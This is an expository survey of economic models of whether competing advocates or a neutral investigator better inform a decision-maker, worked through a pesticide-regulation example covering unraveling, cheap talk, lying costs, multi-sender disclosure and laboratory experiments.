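# Competing Advocates or a Neutral Investigator: Economic Models of Which Informs a Decision-Maker Better

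## The question and the parts of the models

Judges, regulators and others who have to settle a dispute usually know less about it than the people in it. Economists call such a person or body the decision-maker and ask where it should get its information. It can let advocates, who each gain from a particular decision whatever the truth, argue against each other. Or it can rely on a neutral investigator, who has no stake in which side wins, to gather the evidence.

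Economists have built mathematical models of the choice between competing advocates and a neutral investigator since the 1980s. An early paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It found that competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes insufficient, depending largely on how sophisticated and well informed the decision-maker is. The choice has since come up in AI safety, where a proposal called AI debate would train two AI systems to argue against each other before a weaker judge who rewards the winner.

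Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a new pesticide. The manufacturer wants it approved, but a group of residents who live beside the fields where farmers would spray it wants it rejected. The regulator can hold a hearing with both advocates or commission one study from a laboratory with no stake in the decision.

### What the regulator believes and what everyone wants

Every model of this choice starts with a fact that determines the right decision but that the decision-maker cannot observe. Economists call this fact the state. In the pesticide example, there are two possible states, harmful and safe. The state can also be a number, such as the damages a defendant owes a plaintiff in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009).

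Before seeing any evidence, the regulator assigns a probability to each state, which is its prior belief. Suppose half of all pesticides in this chemical family have turned out to be harmful, so the prior probability of harm is 50 percent, and the laboratory's study gets the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever state is true. Out of 100 pesticides, 50 are harmful, and the study flags 40 of them. The other 50 are safe, and the study wrongly flags 10. So 40 of the 50 flagged pesticides are harmful, and a flag should raise the regulator's probability of harm from 50 percent to 80 percent. This revision is called Bayesian updating, and the new belief is the posterior.

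Odds make the arithmetic quicker. A flag is four times as likely from a harmful product as from a safe one (0.8 divided by 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of harm by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. A flag from a second, independent study would multiply them by four again, to 16:1, or about 94 percent. A regulator with a prior of 20 percent, or odds of 1:4, would reach only even odds after one flag. Tamuz notes in *The Value and Cost of Information* (2026) that the posterior must on average equal the prior. Here a flag and a clean result are equally likely and lead to 80 and 20 percent, which average to the prior of 50 percent. A regulator who is sure that the study will raise its estimate of harm should therefore have raised the estimate already.

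The next part of a model is its payoffs, meaning what each participant gains or loses from each decision. In *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002), the public body for which the decision-maker acts loses nothing if the decision fits the state, some amount if the decision-maker chooses the status quo, and more than twice that amount if the decision-maker sides with the wrong party. If the two states are equally likely, the status quo is therefore better than picking a party at random. Each party gets a full prize when its preferred decision wins, a fraction of the prize under the status quo, and nothing when the opponent wins. The parties are advocates because their payoffs depend only on the decision, not on the state.

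The last part of the models is the condition that behaviour be in equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its strategy alone and that beliefs fit the strategies. The maker chooses its words based on how it expects the regulator to interpret them, and the regulator interprets them by considering why the maker chose them. Suppose the regulator plans to approve whenever the maker says "our product is safe". Makers of harmful products will then say it too. Because the statement is equally likely whether or not the product is harmful, the regulator should still put the probability of harm at 50 percent after hearing it. The regulator's trust does not fit the makers' behaviour, so this is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the regulator learns nothing from the statement.

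To work that out, a regulator has to understand the maker's incentives, which is roughly what economists mean by a sophisticated decision-maker. Real decision-makers may not be that sophisticated.

### What an advocate can say

The pesticide maker's assurance was worthless because anyone could give it without losing anything. Other statements are harder to make. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, sorts models of communication by which messages a party can send in each state, and by whether the choice of message itself affects payoffs. Most differences between the results of the theorems on advocates and investigators start with different assumptions on these two points.

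Verifiable evidence is evidence that a party can withhold but cannot forge. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses a definition that goes back to Milgrom and Roberts, in which a message is a set of possible states that must include the true one. If the pesticide leaves 5 micrograms of residue in a litre of stream water, the maker can prove that the figure is exactly 5, prove only that it lies between 0 and 10, or stay silent. It cannot prove that the figure is below 2. Economists call models with such evidence persuasion games. In these games, a skeptical decision-maker infers from silence that the party is hiding something unfavourable to itself, and under some conditions can learn the whole truth from a single advocate.

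Cheap talk is the opposite case. The sender can send any message in any state, and sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. These messages can still carry information when the two sides want partly the same thing. A pesticide maker who wants approval in every state shares no such interest with the regulator.

Some claims fall between these extremes because a party can distort them, but only at a cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the ends of a continuum and argues that real situations usually fall between them. Lying can be costly because auditors may catch a false report and impose a penalty, falsifying numbers takes time and money, and some people dislike lying. A single parameter in the model sets the cost of a lie of a given size. When it is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk, and as it grows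 without limit, the reports approach the truth.

In the middle case, suppose the maker reports the residue figure, gains one unit of profit for each microgram by which the regulator's estimate falls, and pays *d*²/2 for understating the figure by *d* micrograms. (Emons and Fluet use the same formula, plus a fixed charge for testifying at all, reasoning that expert witnesses charge more the more they distort the truth.) A slight understatement earns more than it costs, so the maker never reports honestly. It lowers the figure until the marginal cost, *d*, equals the marginal gain, 1. A regulator who works this out adds one microgram to every report, so if the true figure is 5, the maker reports 4 and the regulator still estimates 5.

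The maker has spent half a unit on a distortion that fooled nobody, but it cannot stop distorting its reports, because the regulator would read an honest 5 as 6. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie departs from what the words literally mean, while deception leaves the listener with a false belief. A bias that the listener can predict is a lie without deception, and a literally true report can mislead someone who expected exaggeration.

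The correction has limits because residue cannot fall below zero. The makers of the cleanest products run out of room to understate, so they all report the same figure. In Kartik's model, where the scale has an end, some of this bunching remains no matter how much the sender loses by lying.

### What it means to learn more

Economists use at least three measures to judge which procedure informs the regulator better. These measures can conflict, as some invented numbers show.

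The neutral study is right 80 percent of the time, as before, and costs €1 million. The hearing costs €200,000. At the hearing, the maker offers only assurances, which the regulator ignores. The residents' group finds and presents verifiable proof of harm for half of the harmful products. Nobody can forge such proof, so the group never presents any against a safe product. When the group presents no proof, the probability of harm falls from 50 percent to one third, and the regulator approves the product.

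The simplest measure is the number of wrong decisions. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim 2014) compares the two systems by their accuracy in a two-way decision of this sort. Out of 100 pesticides, the regulator approves 10 harmful ones and rejects 10 safe ones after the neutral investigator's study, for 20 errors. After the hearing, the regulator approves 25 harmful ones and rejects no safe ones, for 25 errors, so the study is better by this measure.

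That count treats both errors as equally bad, and another agency might not. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter test, under which one signal is more informative than another only if every decision-maker, whatever its payoffs, does at least as well with it. Blackwell's theorem, which Tamuz sets out, says that this holds exactly when the worse signal is a "garbling" of the better one, meaning that someone could produce it by adding noise to the better one, without knowing anything more about the state. For many pairs of signals, including the study and the hearing, neither is more informative than the other by this test. An agency might count one wrongful rejection as equal to nine wrongful approvals, perhaps because farmers have no substitute for the product. It would then reject a product only if it were more than 90 percent sure of harm. The study never makes it more than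 80 percent sure, so it would approve everything, including all 50 harmful products. The hearing would make it certain of harm in 25 cases, which would halve its losses.

Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, argued that procedure should minimise the sum of error costs and the direct costs of running the process, because it isn't worth spending an extra dollar to prevent 99 cents' worth of error. If a wrong decision on a pesticide costs society €10 million on average, the study costs €3 million per case in total (€2 million in expected errors and €1 million in fees), and the hearing costs €2.7 million. If a wrong decision costs €40 million, the study is cheaper, at €9 million against €10.2 million. The hearing is cheaper when an error costs less than €16 million, and the study is cheaper when it costs more.

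| Measure | Neutral study | Hearing | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 100 pesticides | 20 | 25 | Study |
| Loss per 100, if a wrongful rejection counts as nine wrongful approvals | 50 | 25 | Hearing |
| Informativeness in Blackwell's sense | – | – | Neither |
| Total cost per case, at €10 million per error | €3.0 million | €2.7 million | Hearing |
| Total cost per case, at €40 million per error | €9.0 million | €10.2 million | Study |

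A theorem that one procedure "yields more truth" means little until the reader knows how it measures truth. The stakes also matter, because the benefits of greater accuracy vary greatly with the context (Kaplow 1998, *Accuracy in Adjudication*).

### Pure types and real procedures

The hearing is an example of an adversarial procedure, in which the opposed parties gather and present the evidence. The commissioned study is an example of an inquisitorial procedure, in which the decision-maker or a neutral official gathers the evidence or, in some models, controls how much is heard. Emons and Fluet observe that most economists use "inquisitorial" for a neutral search for evidence, but in their own model the inquisitorial arbiter does not search and only decides whether to hear neither party, one or both.

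The names come from law, where they fit only loosely. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025), in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, reject as "fundamentally flawed" the common view that the systems differ in who collects the facts, lawyers in America and judges in continental Europe. Emons and Fluet write that in civil cases the parties supply most of the evidence even in so-called inquisitorial countries, and that the main difference is how far the judge steers them with questions and requests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, conclude from the legal literature that no purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial system exists. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, allows for mixtures by modeling the choice between the systems as a continuous variable.

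Most economists compare the pure types. Iossa and Palumbo acknowledge that interested parties and more independent agents usually provide evidence jointly, but they study the extremes to see what each contributes. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' superior information against the neutrality of an inquisitorial regime they call "idealized", and find that neither regime dominates.

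Real pesticide regulators combine the two approaches. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on studies that the applicant submits, but it also reviews the published scientific literature. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) followed public unease, including a citizens' petition against the weedkiller glyphosate, about assessments that rested mainly on industry studies. It lets third parties point to further data and provides for publicly financed studies to check the evidence in cases of serious controversy. It also keeps the burden of proof on the maker, so the maker loses if no decisive evidence is shown. In the invented hearing, the burden was on the residents, since the regulator approved whenever they had no evidence to show.

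### Revealing, searching and trusting

Arguments for one procedure or the other tend to run together three questions that the models can keep apart.

One question is whether the parties will reveal what they know. Iossa and Palumbo isolate it by holding the amount of searching equal, so the investigator looks for proof twice and each of two parties looks once. Suppose the pesticide is harmful and each look has a 50 percent chance of finding proof. An honest investigator finds nothing only if both looks fail, which happens 25 percent of the time. When the two parties search instead, the regulator sees no proof 50 percent of the time, and the whole difference arises because the maker hides any proof of harm it finds. European law addresses this problem directly by requiring both makers and laboratories to notify the food safety authority of the studies that makers commission for an application.

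The assumption that advocates and neutral investigators search equally hard for new evidence may well be false. An advocate is rewarded for winning and so has a reason to search, while a neutral official on a fixed wage may have little. Paying a single investigator for results can discourage that person from looking for evidence on both sides.

Finally, the regulator has to know whether it can trust the evidence it sees. The EPA demands all the raw data behind a study so that it can verify the results, and it audits laboratories. Such checks make a maker's report less like cheap talk and more like verifiable evidence, but they can't make up for studies that were never run.

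## Unraveling: why one interested party may reveal everything

A regulator that hears only from the pesticide maker may still learn everything the maker knows, as long as the maker cannot forge evidence. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of verifiable data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. In equilibrium, he still discloses everything that matters to the buyer. Economists use the term "unraveling" for the chain of inferences that forces him to disclose it.

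### The argument, step by step

Suppose a pesticide has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and all four grades are equally likely. The maker knows the grade and can prove it at no cost. The regulator decides how many hectares farmers may spray, and allows more when it expects a higher grade. The maker wants the regulator to allow as many hectares as possible.

A maker with grade 4 can prove it and get an estimate of 4. If it stayed silent or made a vague statement such as "at least grade 2" along with makers of worse products, the regulator's estimate would be an average of several grades and so below 4. The grade 4 maker therefore proves its grade. The regulator can work this out, so it knows that a silent maker has grade 3 or lower. The grade 3 maker is now the best of the rest and has the same reason to prove its grade. Silence then means grade 2 or lower, so the grade 2 maker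 proves its grade too. Only the grade 1 maker has nothing to gain from proof, so the regulator can infer grade 1 from silence.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. Any maker can prove its grade, so no maker will settle for an estimate below the truth. The regulator's estimates for the four grades must therefore be at least 1, 2, 3 and 4. But a regulator that updates correctly is right on average, so its estimates must also average 2.5, the average of the true grades. Both conditions hold only if every estimate equals the true grade.

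There is also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores all reports and the maker reports nothing useful, since neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Milgrom excludes this case by requiring the decision-maker to act in its own interest after every possible report, including reports that nobody sends in equilibrium. A regulator that sees proof of grade 4 must therefore take it into account. Milgrom calls the remaining attitude "extreme skepticism", in which the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as the report allows.

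### Removing the premises

The argument requires verifiable evidence that costs nothing to show. The regulator must be skeptical and must know that the maker has this evidence and always wants a higher estimate. The decision must also respond to every change in the estimate, and the maker must have room to show all its evidence, though these last two premises are easier to overlook.

If makers can simply assert a grade, they all claim a 4, and the regulator is left with its prior estimate of 2.5.

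When disclosure is costly, a case Verrecchia analysed in 1983, the makers of the least safe products stay silent. Suppose safety now runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and proving it costs the maker as much as a 0.1 drop in the regulator's estimate. If all makers below some level *t* stay silent, the regulator's estimate after silence is *t*/2. A maker exactly at *t* must be indifferent between proof and silence, so *t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.2. The regulator therefore knows that a silent maker's product is among the least safe fifth, but cannot tell the products in that group apart.

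A regulator can respond to silence by assuming the worst only if it knows which facts the party would want to hide. A company about to sell shares wants investors to value it highly, while one about to buy out its minority shareholders wants a low valuation. If investors don't know which the company is planning, they can't tell whether it is withholding good news or bad. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists ways unraveling can fail, including when the direction of the party's bias depends on what the party knows.

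Some parties want the decision-maker to stay uncertain. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) give the example of a centrist incumbent who cares only about staying in office and knows whether circumstances favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. The two are equally likely. A voter gets 1 from electing the challenger whom circumstances favour, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent, so the voter will replace the incumbent only if at least 90 percent sure which challenger is favoured. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but only if the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one challenger, even though the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases. Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if some group of types (the versions of the party that the decision-maker might be facing) could announce a joint change of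 plan that only they can and want to join, and all of them would gain if the decision-maker understood it correctly. Full disclosure fails this test because both types of incumbent would gain by announcing that they will say nothing.

Unraveling also relies on better makers gaining by setting themselves apart, which may not hold when the regulator can only approve or reject, as in the original pesticide example. As *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* points out, a party with a very good product may not mind sending the same message as parties with somewhat worse ones if all of them get approved. Suppose the regulator approves any product with an expected grade above 2.9, and makers with grades 2, 3 and 4 all choose to prove only "at least grade 2". Their average grade is 3, so the regulator approves all three, including the grade 2 product it would have rejected had it known the grade.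 The better makers gain nothing by proving more. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, in which the regulator reads "at least grade 2" as exactly 2, and theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. When there are two possible decisions and the state varies finely enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the party does as well as if it could have committed to a disclosure plan before learning the state.

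Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In equilibrium the salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item shown.

Finally, a regulator that is not skeptical might treat silence as uninformative and keep its estimate at 2.5. Makers with grades 3 and 4 would still prove their grades, but those with grades 1 and 2 would stay silent and get an estimate above their true grade.

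### A party that may know nothing

Economists have paid most attention to the case in which the party may have nothing to disclose. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which would be hard for a real buyer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers are reluctant to release information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, modelled investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has no news.

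Suppose there is a probability *p* that the pesticide maker has a test result. It can prove a result but cannot prove that it has none. Safety is again equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and disclosure is free. A maker with a result will disclose it only if it shows safety above some cutoff *t*.

After silence, the regulator faces a mixture. Uninformed makers have a total probability of 1 − *p* and an average safety of 1/2. Informed makers with results below *t* have a total probability of *pt* and an average safety of *t*/2. The regulator's estimate is the weighted average of the two groups. At the cutoff, the maker must be indifferent between showing *t* and taking that estimate, so

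*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(*p*/2)*t*² + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0,

and the positive solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that the maker has a result | Cutoff, and estimate after silence | Makers who stay silent | Silent makers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
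| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Unraveling begins as before but stops early. Take *p* = 0.5 and suppose the regulator at first estimates a silent maker's safety at 0.5. Informed makers below 0.5 then stay silent, which lowers the average safety of silent makers to about 0.417. Informed makers between 0.417 and 0.5 now prefer to disclose, which lowers the average again, but only to about 0.414, because the uninformed makers always stay silent and keep it from falling further.

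In the last row of the table, only 1 maker in 100 lacks a result, but 10 in 100 stay silent, so a small doubt about what the party knows lets a much larger number of makers hide their results. This hiding harms the makers that have no result. At *p* = 0.5, their products have an average safety of 0.5, but the regulator rates them at 0.41, the same as a maker that is hiding a result of 0.05.

Outside news can expose a maker that is hiding a result. A maker with a result of 0.35 stays silent if silence leaves the regulator's estimate at 0.41. If an independent report then lowers that estimate to 0.3, the maker does better to disclose its 0.35, which shows that it had the result all along. Jung and Kwon describe the same pattern among managers who respond to bad outside news by disclosing that things are not as bad as investors feared.

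Regulators can also directly reduce doubt about whether a maker has evidence. Under Europe's notification rule for commissioned studies, the food safety authority knows which makers should have results, so it can infer that those who stay silent probably have unfavorable ones.

The chance to hide bad results can also change what a party does before it has any results. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, consider a manager who chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble worth 0 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 3. The manager's payoff is what an observer believes the project is worth, and the observer doesn't see which project the manager chose. With probability *q*, the manager gets proof of the outcome. If the observer expects the safe project, a manager who shows nothing gets 4. The manager can then gamble, show a 6 and hide a 0, for an average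 of 4 + *q*, so the safe project cannot be the equilibrium choice. When *q* is at most one half, the manager always gambles, the observer expects it, and the manager gets 3 on average. In their general model, the manager can lose close to half of the best possible payoff, but not more than half.

### More skepticism, and promises made in advance

In the table, silence earns a maker 0.41 when the regulator thinks it has even odds of holding a result, and 0.24 when the regulator is 90 percent sure. Rappoport proves a general version of this pattern for evidence of any structure, such as a prosecutor's mixture of DNA, witnesses and other forensic findings. A party can imitate another that holds less evidence simply by leaving things out. The decision-maker expects more evidence if, in every such pair, it thinks the better-supplied party relatively more likely than before. Rappoport shows that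 every message then earns the party a less favourable decision, whatever the decision-maker's preferences, and that no other change of belief has this effect across the board. (He assumes that the players reach the equilibrium that is best for the decision-maker.)

An advocate therefore always prefers the decision-maker to think it has little evidence to show. Rappoport connects this to the "CSI effect", the finding in one study that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A prosecutor choosing a jury would want to avoid such jurors.

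A regulator might try to do better by committing in advance to how it will respond to silence. It could promise to treat silent makers harshly, to force more of them to disclose, or generously, to spare the uninformed. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) studied such commitments in "evidence games", where the party wants the same thing whatever it knows and can imitate parties that hold less evidence. They found that, under certain conditions on the decision-maker's preferences, commitment brings no gain, because one equilibrium without it gives the decision-maker as much as the best possible promise would. In that equilibrium, which they called truth-leaning, the party tells the truth whenever it has nothing to lose by doing so, and the decision-maker takes unexpected messages at face value.

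The pesticide example shows why. Let *p* = 0.5, and suppose the regulator accepts proven results but commits in advance to rating silence at a fixed value *s*, aiming to keep its average squared error small. In equilibrium, *s* is 0.41 and the error is 0.057. A harsher rating of 0.3 brings more makers forward, but it underrates the uninformed ones so badly that the error rises to 0.066. A more generous rating of 0.5 raises the error to 0.063. Minimizing the error over *s* gives the same quadratic equation as before. A maker right at the cutoff gets an accurate rating whether it speaks or not, so the regulator gains nothing by moving that maker from one group to the other. The best it can do is rate the silent makers at their average, which it already does in equilibrium.

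This result depends on selecting the equilibrium that favours the decision-maker, and the example of the centrist politician shows that such equilibria can require implausible interpretations of silence. Evidence games avoid this problem because every truth-leaning outcome passes Gieczewski and Titova's test, as they show.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that the most doubtful premise is the receiver's skepticism. In Jin, Luca and Martin's (2021) *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, subjects played a simple disclosure game in which informed senders could reveal or withhold what they knew and receivers had to respond. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers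 were not skeptical enough about silence, so it made sense for senders to hide bad news.

Farina and Leccese, in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave senders two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders then revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one attribute, but receivers did not become more skeptical.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested hiding and selection side by side with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls carried the letter A, 25 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. In the yellow urn, the shares were 10, 20, 25 and 45 percent. The sender saw the urn's colour and several balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one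 ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when the stated probability was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Each subject played 30 rounds in one role, and the analysis uses the last 15.

Senders who could show every ball drawn should have shown all of them except possibly the Ds. Withholding a D is harmless because the receiver should assume that a missing ball is a D. With full unraveling, senders would therefore have shown at least 78 percent of the balls when one was drawn and 73 percent when three were, but they showed 66 and 63 percent. Receivers who saw no balls overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

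Hiding almost vanished when the computer drew 10 or 50 balls, because senders could choose good ones to show instead. Whether that hurts the receiver depends on how many balls the sender has. A sender with 10 balls from a red urn has at least three As about 90 percent of the time, against 7 percent for a yellow urn, so three As are very strong evidence of a red urn. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields at least three As about 89 percent of the time, so showing three means little. Farina and colleagues measured how much information reached the receiver by the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receiver's guess. They also calculated this correlation for an ideal receiver who knew how senders in that treatment behaved.

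| Most balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Predicted correlation | With an ideal receiver | With the actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The senders revealed more than the theory predicts in five of the six treatments. Most played close to the equilibrium strategy, but a minority (17 percent in the treatment with three balls out of 50) showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. They could not lie, since the balls were real, but they seemed unwilling to mislead, even though this cost them money.

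The receivers wasted much of this information. They discounted selected evidence, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they guessed 82 percent on average when it was the only ball drawn and 64 percent when the sender had picked it from 50, and in every treatment their guesses were too high on average. Their mistakes about selected evidence were about as large as their mistakes about silence, but did more harm overall because receivers met selected evidence far more often.

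In a simulation of the treatment with one ball, Farina and colleagues found that forcing senders to disclose would leave the correlation at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before, and raise it only to 0.34 if they learned to read the evidence correctly on average. Part of the reason is that deception-averse senders sometimes withhold a good ball from a bad urn to avoid misleading receivers, and compulsory disclosure would prevent that.

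### When one advocate is enough

Through unraveling, the decision-maker learns only what the party knows. If the maker's own tests are unreliable, an investigator with new data can still help. If the maker knows the true grade and all the other premises hold, the regulator can infer the grade from the maker's disclosure or silence. A residents' group with its own proof of the grade would then add nothing, and neither would a neutral study, so the regulator could save the €1 million. Milgrom and Roberts began from this single-party result when they asked what competition between advocates adds.

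## When a second, opposed party adds information

Many regulators aren't skeptical enough for unraveling to work, and some don't know which facts a maker would want to hide. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informed parties can make up for both weaknesses, but only if the parties' interests conflict in the right way.

### Opposition in place of skepticism

In the example with four safety grades, the naive regulator estimates 2.5 after silence, so the maker can hide a grade of 1 or 2. If a residents' group also knows the grade, can prove it, and wants the estimate to be as low as possible, it will prove a grade of 1 or 2, because silence would leave the estimate at 2.5. The maker still proves a grade of 3 or 4, so the regulator learns the grade in all four cases without inferring anything from silence.

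Vague evidence doesn't help the maker either. Suppose the maker proves only "at least grade 2", and the naive regulator estimates 3. If the true grade is 2, the residents will prove it, and if it is 4, the maker gains by proving it. Any wrong estimate on this scale is too high or too low, so one of the two parties always wants to correct it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, credit Milgrom and Roberts with the general result that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some party wants that state known. To prove it, suppose the regulator made the wrong decision in some state in equilibrium. At least one informed party would prefer the decision the regulator would make if it knew the truth. That party could prove the state at no cost, and the regulator would then decide correctly, whatever anyone else had shown. The party would gain by changing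 its message, so this could not have been an equilibrium.

The proof requires that the party who wants the truth known has the evidence and can show it for free, and that the regulator can tell when evidence proves a claim. The regulator doesn't have to be skeptical, know what each party wants, or have thought of the relevant fact beforehand. For example, the residents can bring up a risk to groundwater that the regulator had never considered.

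Milgrom and Roberts identify two situations in which competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for the decision-maker to be knowledgeable and sophisticated. One is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, any wrong decision that matters to them hurts one side, and that side will correct it.

In the other, the decision-maker wants to advance the parties' own welfare. Suppose the regulator wants to maximise the maker's profit plus the residents' welfare, and approving a product would earn the maker €3 million but cost the residents €5 million. Approval would lower the total by €2 million compared with rejection. The residents would lose, so they will prove the harm. Even when the parties' interests partly coincide, any wrong decision lowers the total, so it leaves at least one party worse off than the right decision would,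 and that party will prove the facts against it.

### Costs and independent evidence

The result is weaker when evidence is costly to show. In the earlier example with safety from 0 to 1, the maker stayed silent about the least safe fifth of products when proof cost as much as a 0.1 drop in the estimate. If the residents face the same cost, the maker proves results more than 0.1 above the estimate that follows silence, and the residents prove results more than 0.1 below it. The products in between remain unproven, and they still make up a fifth of the total, though possibly a different fifth.

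The residents help a naive regulator much more. If the regulator still estimates 0.5 after silence, the maker alone leaves every product below 0.6 unproven. With the residents present, only products between 0.4 and 0.6 remain unproven, and their average matches the regulator's estimate of 0.5.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out that most earlier models give all informed parties the same information. It instead studies parties with independent signals about the state. Each party then has to consider how other parties' evidence will change the decision-maker's belief. When a party at the cutoff stays silent, the decision-maker's belief differs from the party's own, and the party can expect more evidence to narrow that gap.

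This can make a second source harmful. Suppose the maker again pays 0.1 to prove its result, but a university laboratory now has a 50 percent chance of publishing the true value. Proving a result at the cutoff *t* raises the regulator's estimate from *t*/2 to *t*, but only if the laboratory publishes nothing, so the expected gain is *t*/4. Setting that equal to the cost of 0.1 gives *t* = 0.4, so the maker hides results up to 0.4 instead of 0.2. With the laboratory, the regulator's average squared error rises fourfold, from about 0.0007 to 0.0027.

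If hiding evidence is what costs money, perhaps because of fines, the laboratory instead leads the maker to disclose more. A maker that expects exposure gains less from hiding a bad result and still risks the fine.

### When both sides prefer silence

Suppose the opposing party is not the residents but a rival maker whose pesticide contains the same active ingredient. Each maker will prove that the other's formula leaves more residue on crops. Neither will prove that the shared ingredient harms farm workers, because the regulator would ban both products. A naive regulator never hears about the harm, however fiercely the two firms compete for customers. The farm workers would want the regulator to know about the harm, but they have no evidence of it.

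Residents and a pesticide's maker can also both want to hide the same fact. If news of contaminated wells would halve the price of the residents' houses, they might oppose the pesticide on every other ground but not mention the wells.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may have to be combined with skepticism in settings like these. A regulator that knows to ask about the shared ingredient can treat both makers' silence as bad news, and the makers' rivalry brings out defects in individual products that the regulator would not have known to ask about.

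### Refuting a claim without proving the truth

In the models so far, the parties could prove the exact state. Real evidence is often weaker, because a document may show that one account is wrong without showing which account is right. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied parties with conflicting preferences who speak in turn and have limited ability to prove their claims. They found that "surprisingly little provability" is enough for the decision-maker to interpret the parties' messages in a way that leads to the truth, even if the decision-maker knows very little about their preferences or strategies.

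Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, describes a rule under which the decision-maker believes any claim unless another party refutes it. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, define evidence as refuting a state if the party presenting it could not have done so in that state.

*Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman 2023) illustrates the rule with two lawyers arguing about damages. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant's lawyer wants a low figure and can only pick one figure and prove, if true, that the damages do not equal it. The plaintiff's lawyer speaks first and names a figure. The defendant's lawyer then presents the evidence and names another figure. The judge accepts the first figure unless the evidence refutes it, in which case the judge accepts the second.

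Suppose the damages could be any multiple of €1,000 from €0 to €100,000, and the true amount is €40,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer claims €60,000, the opponent proves that this is wrong, names €0 and wins. The opponent cannot refute a claim of exactly €40,000, and a lower claim would bring the plaintiff less. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore tells the truth, and the judge awards the right amount.

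The rule requires only that, in every possible state, an opponent can answer any false claim a speaker might gain from with evidence that could not exist if the claim were true. Nobody has to be able to prove what the true state is. In the example, the evidence rules out one figure and leaves the other 100 open.

Lipman notes that the rule works even if the judge doesn't know the range of possible damages or which lawyer wants the higher figure. If the first lawyer secretly wanted a low award and claimed €20,000, the second would refute it and name €100,000. But Lipman adds that the method fails if both lawyers speak at once, because the defendant's lawyer would have to guess which of 100 false figures to rule out.

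With only one party, such weak evidence is nearly useless. A lone lawyer for the defendant could rule out €100,000, and a judge who assumed the worst would then award €99,000, whether the true damage was €98,000 or nothing. Mathis shows that a lone party that always wants a lower figure must instead be able to prove, for each possible amount, that the damages are no higher than that amount. This means excluding all the higher amounts at once, whereas the opponent in Lipman's example has to exclude only the amount that the other side has claimed.

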